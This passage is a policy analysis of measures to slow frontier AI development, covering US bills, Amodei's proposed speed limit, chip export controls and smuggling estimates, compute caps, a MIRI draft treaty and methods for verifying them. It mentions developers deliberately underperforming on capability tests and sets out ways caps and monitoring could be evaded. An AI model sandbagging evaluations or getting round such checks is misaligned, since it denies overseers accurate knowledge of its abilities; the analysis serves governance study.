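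*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI draft's other measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's baseline. The current Congress ends in early January, so lawmakers would have to reintroduce any of these proposals that had not passed by then. If Congress passed the draft in spring 2027 with the same delay, most of its rules would begin in autumn 2028.

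### A legal wait between models

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but the proposal included no limit on how fast developers could improve their models.

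By November, Amodei wanted more, and he listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. His speed limit would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. He still thinks stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable.

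The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than any single wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Each extra day of waiting therefore adds about two days to the total delay. At that rate, a 90-day wait would cause a delay of about six months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

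Enforcing a waiting period requires someone to see how a company uses a model it has not released. Customers and rivals cannot tell whether engineers are testing a new model for safety or using it to write training code. Evaluators inside the company might be able to, but much of the difference lies in the purpose of the work. A developer could also change when the waiting period starts by finishing training slightly later or by calling an improved model a minor update. The law would need to define a new frontier model in a way that works for continual small improvements as well as for large training runs.

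Hashim and colleagues also mention limiting the percentage of compute that companies use for research and development. This is close to the common rule in Gan's model, but enforcing it would require checking how companies used their compute. Limits on measured capability would target the danger more directly, but a developer could avoid them by deliberately doing badly on the tests or by choosing tests that miss a model's new abilities.

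### The case against licensing

Leading companies might use licensing to keep out new competitors. When Amodei called for a government power to block releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that he wanted to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In November, the signatories of an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement, including Hendrycks, did accuse the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The suspicion dates back at least to 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models.

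The main proposals exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge that such rules would keep newcomers out. A start-up with little revenue would escape most of the duties in the July FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic and OpenAI would bear them. But a company that grew past the threshold would still face officials whose tests and habits had developed around the incumbents. Revenue thresholds can also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

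Incumbents can also benefit from a law that is too weak. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. He feared that passing it would forestall stronger rules. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for speed limits and wanted states to be free to go beyond federal law in most areas. He also opposes letting compliance with a federal law protect companies from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz strongly supports him on this. If these terms survived negotiations in Congress, they would make a weak federal law less useful to the companies.

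Licensing is hardest to apply to open-weight models. A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw that access, as Anthropic did in June, but no developer can recall copies that people have downloaded. A regulator would therefore have one chance to judge an open-weight model and might reasonably demand more evidence before approving it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to end users' access and shut a model down completely, which is impossible once other people run the model on their own computers. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Many open-weight developers would therefore be exempt, but the largest would have to choose between complying and keeping their models open.

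Regulators may also be too slow or know too little. Amodei accepts that they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. If five developers each released a model every two months, an AI regulator would have to complete 30 reviews a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

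If companies need approval to release a model, an overworked regulator delays every model, safe or dangerous, whereas if they may release one unless the regulator objects, dangerous models get through. Delaying every model partly helps someone whose main aim is to slow the race, but the delay is arbitrary and gives companies a reason to seek political favours. The June order shows that this danger is real, because officials singled out one company without publishing a standard that others could follow. Amodei's proposal includes safeguards against political favouritism, but they work only if courts and officials can act before a delayed model becomes obsolete.

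### Companies and users abroad

A country can enforce a licence on a company that has laboratories, data centres or customers in its territory. The EU relies heavily on customers, since the AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever it trained the model. A company can escape the Act by leaving the European market, which would reduce its sales but not slow its research. Limits on training and internal use work best where the research happens, so the United States and China are in the strongest position to impose them.

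American developers could train some models in foreign data centres, but Congress could apply a rule to American companies wherever they train. Moving the whole company abroad would be much harder, because developers depend on American staff, investors and customers. California has less power over developers, since a company could move its research to another state and still sell to Californians. Users can change supplier more easily than developers can move, and someone who loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one.

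No domestic licence binds a foreign government. National rules may not even bind the government that makes them. The EU AI Act excludes AI used purely for military and national security purposes, and China's registration rules cover services to the public. A government could make its companies wait before launching a product while its armed forces rushed to use the same technology. The June order directly served the interstate race because it was meant to keep advanced AI away from foreigners.

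Gan's model shows that slowing developers in only one country may raise global risk. Amodei argues, however, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He therefore combines his proposed speed limit with strict export controls.

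## Export controls and what the data show

Amodei wants strict export controls alongside his speed limit so that American developers can slow down without Chinese developers overtaking them. The United States can impose these controls because a few companies in friendly countries make the best AI chips and the machines that produce them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. American law also covers many foreign goods made with American technology, so Washington can restrict a chip that has never been in the United States.

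### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance, the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it scores at least 4,800. The limit drops to 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips.

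Other rules make it harder for China to produce its own chips by restricting the machines and software needed to make advanced processors and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory. This memory supplies the processor with data, and without it a fast AI chip is idle much of the time. End-user rules apply to buyers rather than products. They cover military users and companies on a government blacklist. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on that list since 2019.

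BIS can still approve exports that require a licence, and its policy for reviewing applications often matters more than the threshold for requiring a licence. BIS refuses applications by default under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review gives an exporter that meets the conditions a real chance of approval.

### Four years of changes

The first controls date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that were nearly as fast as the restricted ones but had slower connections to one another. BIS then dropped connection speed as a criterion, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April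 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers and controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies owned by listed firms, but it suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

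The biggest relaxation came in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since then BIS has mostly closed gaps. In May 2026 it issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, a rule that Quartz (2026) reports had applied since 2023. The need for this guidance suggests that some sellers had ignored or misunderstood the rule.

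### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the export terms for the H200. BIS reviews a license application case by case if the chip has a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

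| Chip | Approximate performance score | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in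 Taiwan enter the country on their way to China, which lets the government collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that China can legally buy, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation there. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors about the halt on 17 November but did not explain it or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month.

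Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that has restricted this since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, whatever the destination, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Significant means a combined performance score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centres.

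The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Because the rule depends on what the exporter knows, it gives Chinese customers a reason to hide who owns them.

Congress may soon tighten the controls further. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that lawmakers moved in July to add three measures to the annual defence bill and that Beijing denounced the measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China, the Chip Security Act is meant to make diverted chips easier to find, and the MATCH Act is meant to align the Netherlands and other allies with US controls on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate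 Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed to add them to the bill and that the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months.

BIS already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell licences, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from approving Blackwell sales the way Trump approved H200 sales. The House has separately passed a bill on renting chips abroad, by 369 votes to 22. That bill would give much of what BIS did in November a firmer legal basis.

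### Chips approved, delivered and smuggled

Licences are a poor guide to how many chips reach China. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed how many chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell in China and how many BIS had approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

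| Number of chips | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China |
| 879,000 | Chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 600,000 | H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 |
| About 90,000 | Licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October, assuming $27,000 each |

The last row comes from Nvidia's reported quarterly sales of $2.4 billion. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. A US official said in July that exports so far had been minimal, so Nvidia can't have sold many before the quarter began. Either most of the chips arrived after the quarter ended or one of the reports is wrong.

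The chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. The Chinese government had therefore become at least as great an obstacle as the American government to sales of the H200 in China, the most powerful Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to license.

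Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other equipment, that is about a million chips, far more than the think tank estimated.

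The two estimates cover different periods, and SemiAnalysis measures power instead of counting chips, so the difference between them doesn't show that smuggling has grown sevenfold. But if the newer figure is even roughly right, Chinese companies have obtained many more restricted chips illegally than they bought under licence in the one quarter of large H200 sales. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so the controls still put buyers who evade them at a disadvantage.

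### China's share of compute and its own production

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful public count of where AI compute is located. It uses public information on 500 large AI systems built since 2019 and adds up their computing performance. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China about 15 per cent. However, the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose systems that use restricted chips. It also counted systems by location, so American chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not add to China's share.

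In Gan's models, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a fifth as much compute as the leader would do its own research 45 per cent as fast. It could also copy the leader's work. This may explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders with so much less hardware. It also limits what export controls can achieve, because halving a rival's compute would slow its own research by only 29 per cent.

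Estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC had already made more than two million silicon dies for Huawei's AI chips, which Huawei obtained through intermediaries despite the controls. Huawei's best chip at the time used two dies, so the company had enough for about a million chips if it could get enough memory. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore a bad measure of what Chinese factories could make alone.

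*China's AI Chip Deficit* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) multiplied estimates of Huawei's output by each chip's performance and compared the total with Nvidia's. It put Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and forecast 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if it made more chips every year, because Nvidia's output could grow faster. The forecast relied on Huawei's published plans and its difficulty getting advanced manufacturing and memory, so a breakthrough in either would make it too low.

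### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between models is the most direct measure of what matters in the race, but it is also the measure least directly connected to chips. Analysts usually express the gap as the number of months between a leader first reaching a given test score and a follower matching it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which seems to put the gap at about twice Raschka's three months.

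The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Raschka's calculation uses an index that combines many abilities, so a model's strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. Developers can also raise a model's average faster than its ability to break into a computer by training it towards well-known general tests or on a rival's answers to similar questions. Raschka also made his comparison seven weeks later, which gave developers more time to produce new models. The longer gap matters more to a government that fears cyberattacks, and the shorter one to a business choosing a general assistant.

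Both figures compare open models with closed ones. The best open model happens to be Chinese, but neither figure is strictly a measure of the gap between China and the United States. Both also leave out unreleased models. American companies delayed several releases in 2026, for their own safety reasons or because the government required it, and each delay could shorten the gap between public models without changing what the laboratories could do.

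### Did the controls buy time to be careful?

Supporters of export controls often argue that the controls give the leading country time to be cautious. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that effective, well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to learn to see what goes on inside a model and still reach very powerful AI before their authoritarian rivals. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader likewise gains a great deal from a pause that ends before the follower catches up.

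For this to work, export controls have to lengthen the lead, and the leader has to use some of it to slow down. The public evidence on the first condition is discouraging. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates from late 2026 range from three to seven months. These studies use different tests, so they don't prove that the lead has shrunk, but none shows a lead of one or two years.

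The controls might still have worked, since the lead could have been shorter without them. Chinese companies legally bought weakened versions of Nvidia's best chips until late 2023, and a large stock of chips remains useful for years. Amodei's condition was good enforcement, and about a million smuggled chips would be a serious failure of it. The strongest evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Measuring the effect on the lead, however, would require knowing how Chinese models would have developed with unlimited chips.

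American developers have used very little of whatever lead they had. Their pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay came closest to Amodei's idea, but forecasters thought even that would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

Gan calculates that if copying supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, a three-month lead lasts about six months after the leader halts. A lead of six or seven months would last 12 to 14 months. That is much longer than any company has used, but it barely reaches the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei now wants.

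Companies have a good reason not to use the country's lead over China to slow down, because each has to worry about its nearest rival. Anthropic may be six months ahead of every Chinese developer but only six weeks ahead of OpenAI. If it halts development for three months, it stays ahead of China but falls behind OpenAI. Export controls don't address this domestic competition. Only a common rule for American developers, such as the speed limit Amodei proposes, would let them use the national lead to slow down together, and no such rule existed while the controls were being tested.

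### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The main argument against the controls is that they create the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely would have little reason to settle for Huawei's. Once it has adapted its software to Chinese chips, it may not switch back. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions could help Huawei, Cambricon and others in a way that subsidies never could, at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made the same case for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", though he had a commercial interest in selling there.

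Sales figures support part of this argument. Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025 as Chinese customers looked for alternatives to American chips, and an industry with guaranteed customers can invest more and learn faster.

But China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a large national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Beijing's response to the H200 is even stronger evidence against Huang's view. When Washington offered a much better chip than Huawei could make, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own producers. If Beijing limits foreign chips whenever they threaten domestic ones, selling China more of them will not keep it dependent for long. Beijing might have trusted American supply more, however, if the United States had never cut it off.

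A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many Chinese factories can supply. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has produced fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, but the process takes more steps and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the more advanced kind of machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If that effort succeeds, the controls on equipment will lose much of their force, and Chinese chipmakers will already have customers because of the controls on chips.

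DeepSeek is the usual example of controls forcing companies to train more efficiently. The company reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, one of the versions weakened for China. Its engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the result was roughly in line with falling costs, since V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He also cited a report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so its total spending was far above the cost of one run.

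Chip scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers towards efficiency. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could apply them to far more chips, so the improvement made a given amount of compute more powerful everywhere rather than simply cancelling the American advantage. That is an unwelcome side effect for anyone who wants to slow AI development as a whole. It also means that a fixed hardware limit permits more capable models each year.

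### Which race the controls slow

The controls bind Chinese developers through their suppliers, so they need consent from the governments that host those suppliers but not from Beijing. This is why the MATCH Act concerns the Netherlands. The controls also need enforcement in third countries, and the November rule added five of them because chips might be diverted to China. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since that rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects that Chinese developers may do more of their training at home and run the finished models overseas.

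Export controls are weakest at detecting smuggling. Customs officers can miss a chip that fits in a suitcase, and the government learns the scale of smuggling years later, if at all. Late detection is less dangerous under export controls than under a treaty, because the United States has not slowed its own AI development in return for China's compliance. Every chip stopped helps, even if many others get through.

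Export controls make it more expensive for China to move fast, but they barely change what either government gains from winning the interstate race. They can therefore slow China without giving either side a reason to stop. Beijing's interpretation of the controls determines whether they also reduce trust between the rivals or give Washington something to bargain with.

Export controls on chips do not slow the commercial race among American companies and may speed it up. The January rule lets Nvidia sell to China only if American customers do not have to wait, and chips that it cannot sell in China are available to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The June order that shut off Anthropic's models did affect an American company, but only because the government applied export law to the company's own product. Chip controls also affect commercial competition across borders by raising costs for DeepSeek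 and Moonshot AI, but those companies have kept cutting prices.

The effect also fades as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose Chinese factories could supply 20 per cent of the compute that China wants, and controls block 80 per cent of the rest. China then loses 64 per cent of its compute, and by Gan's square-root rule its own research slows by 40 per cent. If Chinese factories could supply 60 per cent, equally strict controls would remove only 32 per cent of the compute and slow research by about 18 per cent. McGuire's forecast implies that China will not reach that point soon. An American government that wants to use the controls to gain time for caution would have to decide to be cautious before then.

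## Compute caps and the technical means of checking them

A cautious government could cap its own developers' compute, alone or by agreement with a rival. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is a natural thing to limit because frontier training needs enormous amounts of it and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

A compute cap can apply to a training run, a site or an owner. A cap on a training run limits the number of calculations that go into one model. A cap on a site limits how many chips an operator may connect in one place, and therefore how fast it can train a model. A cap on an owner's total holdings is the hardest to evade because it covers every use of the chips, but it also restricts harmless work such as answering customers' questions.

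*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Four of them cap the number of operations in a training run, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. The caps differ by a factor of a thousand because little is known about how much training would produce a dangerous model.

### From chips to operations

The number of operations in a training run is

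chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, which many proposals use as their unit of computing capacity, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Sixteen H100s at 50 per cent utilisation therefore do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^21 a day. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

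With 16-bit numbers, each chip would be half as fast, so the same run would take twice as long. A cap on speed therefore has to specify which kind of operation it counts.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full draft treaty based on these numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

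| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |
| Connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

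The limits on sites and training runs work together. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. The separate limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have open weights, so governments can't recall them but can try to stop people from improving them much.

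Members would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites. They would update a register of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The United States and China would each have a veto over the coalition's decisions. They could also limit annual chip production, which would slow the growth in compute that shortens the response window in Gan's model.

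Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, risk leaking secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They considered destroying the chips, which might mean a country needed a decade or more to rebuild enough to break out. But they decided that monitoring would be good enough and would keep existing AI services running.

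### What wears a cap away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to the historical estimate in the MIRI draft, the number needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, partly to leave a margin below DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. If the trend held, that margin was gone by December 2026, 16 months after the models on which the draft based its limits. A run at the cap would by then match one that took more than 4 × 10^24 operations when those models came out.

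A regulator could lower the cap at the same rate, but the site limit would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here. Without it, a cap would push developers to compete on efficiency, much as the chip shortage pushed DeepSeek to do.

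A cap on training can also miss reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer then trains it on the results. Making the attempts looks like ordinary use of a finished model, so a developer could run them openly on monitored chips and do the training, which takes less compute, on unmonitored ones.

Finished models can do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at it for this to matter much. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A treaty that left such models running would now need checks on what they were working on. The draft describes this as harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and perhaps impossible.

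A developer can also avoid a per-site limit by splitting a run across sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s have about as much capacity as one cluster of 1,000, which could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. Splitting the work slows the run because the sites have to exchange model updates, but researchers are working on methods that exchange less. The MIRI draft forbids linking small clusters and researching these methods.

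### One cap, two races

A cap adopted by Congress, for instance through the limits on development inputs that the SAFE AI draft would allow, would bind American companies and could slow the commercial race among them. The government could check compliance by demanding sales records, searching buildings and questioning employees under oath. Cloud companies already record who uses how many chips and for how long, for billing. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the compute thresholds adopted so far rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

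Self-reporting may be tolerable for a domestic compute cap, because a company that hid a large cluster would have to keep its staff, landlord and electricity supplier quiet. A government cheating on a treaty could order all of them to keep quiet, so the same cap needs much stronger checks when the United States and China adopt it together. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how either country would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules honestly, although the search for small sites would depend heavily on domestic police and regulators.

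A cap that covers too few countries also works only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They think another country would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and check what the declared ones are doing. The table summarises the available methods.

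| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and supply-chain tracking | Who received which chips | Smuggled chips and older untracked ones | Each owner's capacity | Partly in use; full tracking needs access to factories |
| On-site inspection | Chips added to or missing from declared sites | Undeclared sites | Layout and equipment | Now, with the host's consent |
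| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones, and what any site is computing | Location and size | Now |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match declared work | Hidden connections, and work whose results stay inside | Little, if the design works | Pilots |
| On-chip mechanisms | Operations done by each chip | Chips without the mechanism, or with a compromised one | Little by design | Years away |
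| Re-running sampled work | False declarations | Work at undeclared sites | Possibly code, models and user data | Pilots |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the source knows | Now |

New chips are relatively easy to track because, as with export controls, governments have only a few suppliers to watch, including three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Governments could station inspectors at the factories and stop production wherever tracking failed. This would be harder in China, which would have to admit inspectors to a chip industry it is building to escape American control.

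Existing chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It located the data centres of only 15 per cent, though it searched only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

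Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one public test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The table below compares visibility with training time, assuming 8-bit operations and 50 per cent utilisation. It includes 10^26 operations because California's SB 53 starts to apply at that scale.

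| H100s at a hidden site | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Visibility without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Usually detectable |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Hard to miss |

A low cap is therefore much harder to police than a high one. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 operations have to find sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings, while a limit of 10^26 would let them concentrate on sites visible in satellite images. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after a little over four years 10^24 operations will achieve what 10^26 achieve now. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then train in 12 days a model that would take it more than three years today.

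Electricity records also miss small clusters of AI chips. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. Nor can power use show whether a large computer is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

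A government that tried to hide a site could conceal a larger one than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. They also warn that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whistleblowers and spies can reveal activity that satellite images don't show. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would ban, so agencies could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared into secret work. But a small site employs few people who might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out progress on algorithms at secret sites. Researchers could test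 an idea there, then try to use it in a larger run at a declared site.

### Checking what declared chips do

The simplest way to check a compute cap is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But a chip that stays in its rack may still be training a forbidden model, so inspectors also need evidence of what it is computing.

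*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that anyone can check against the original data without being able to reconstruct the data from them. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some records at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks the result.

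If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

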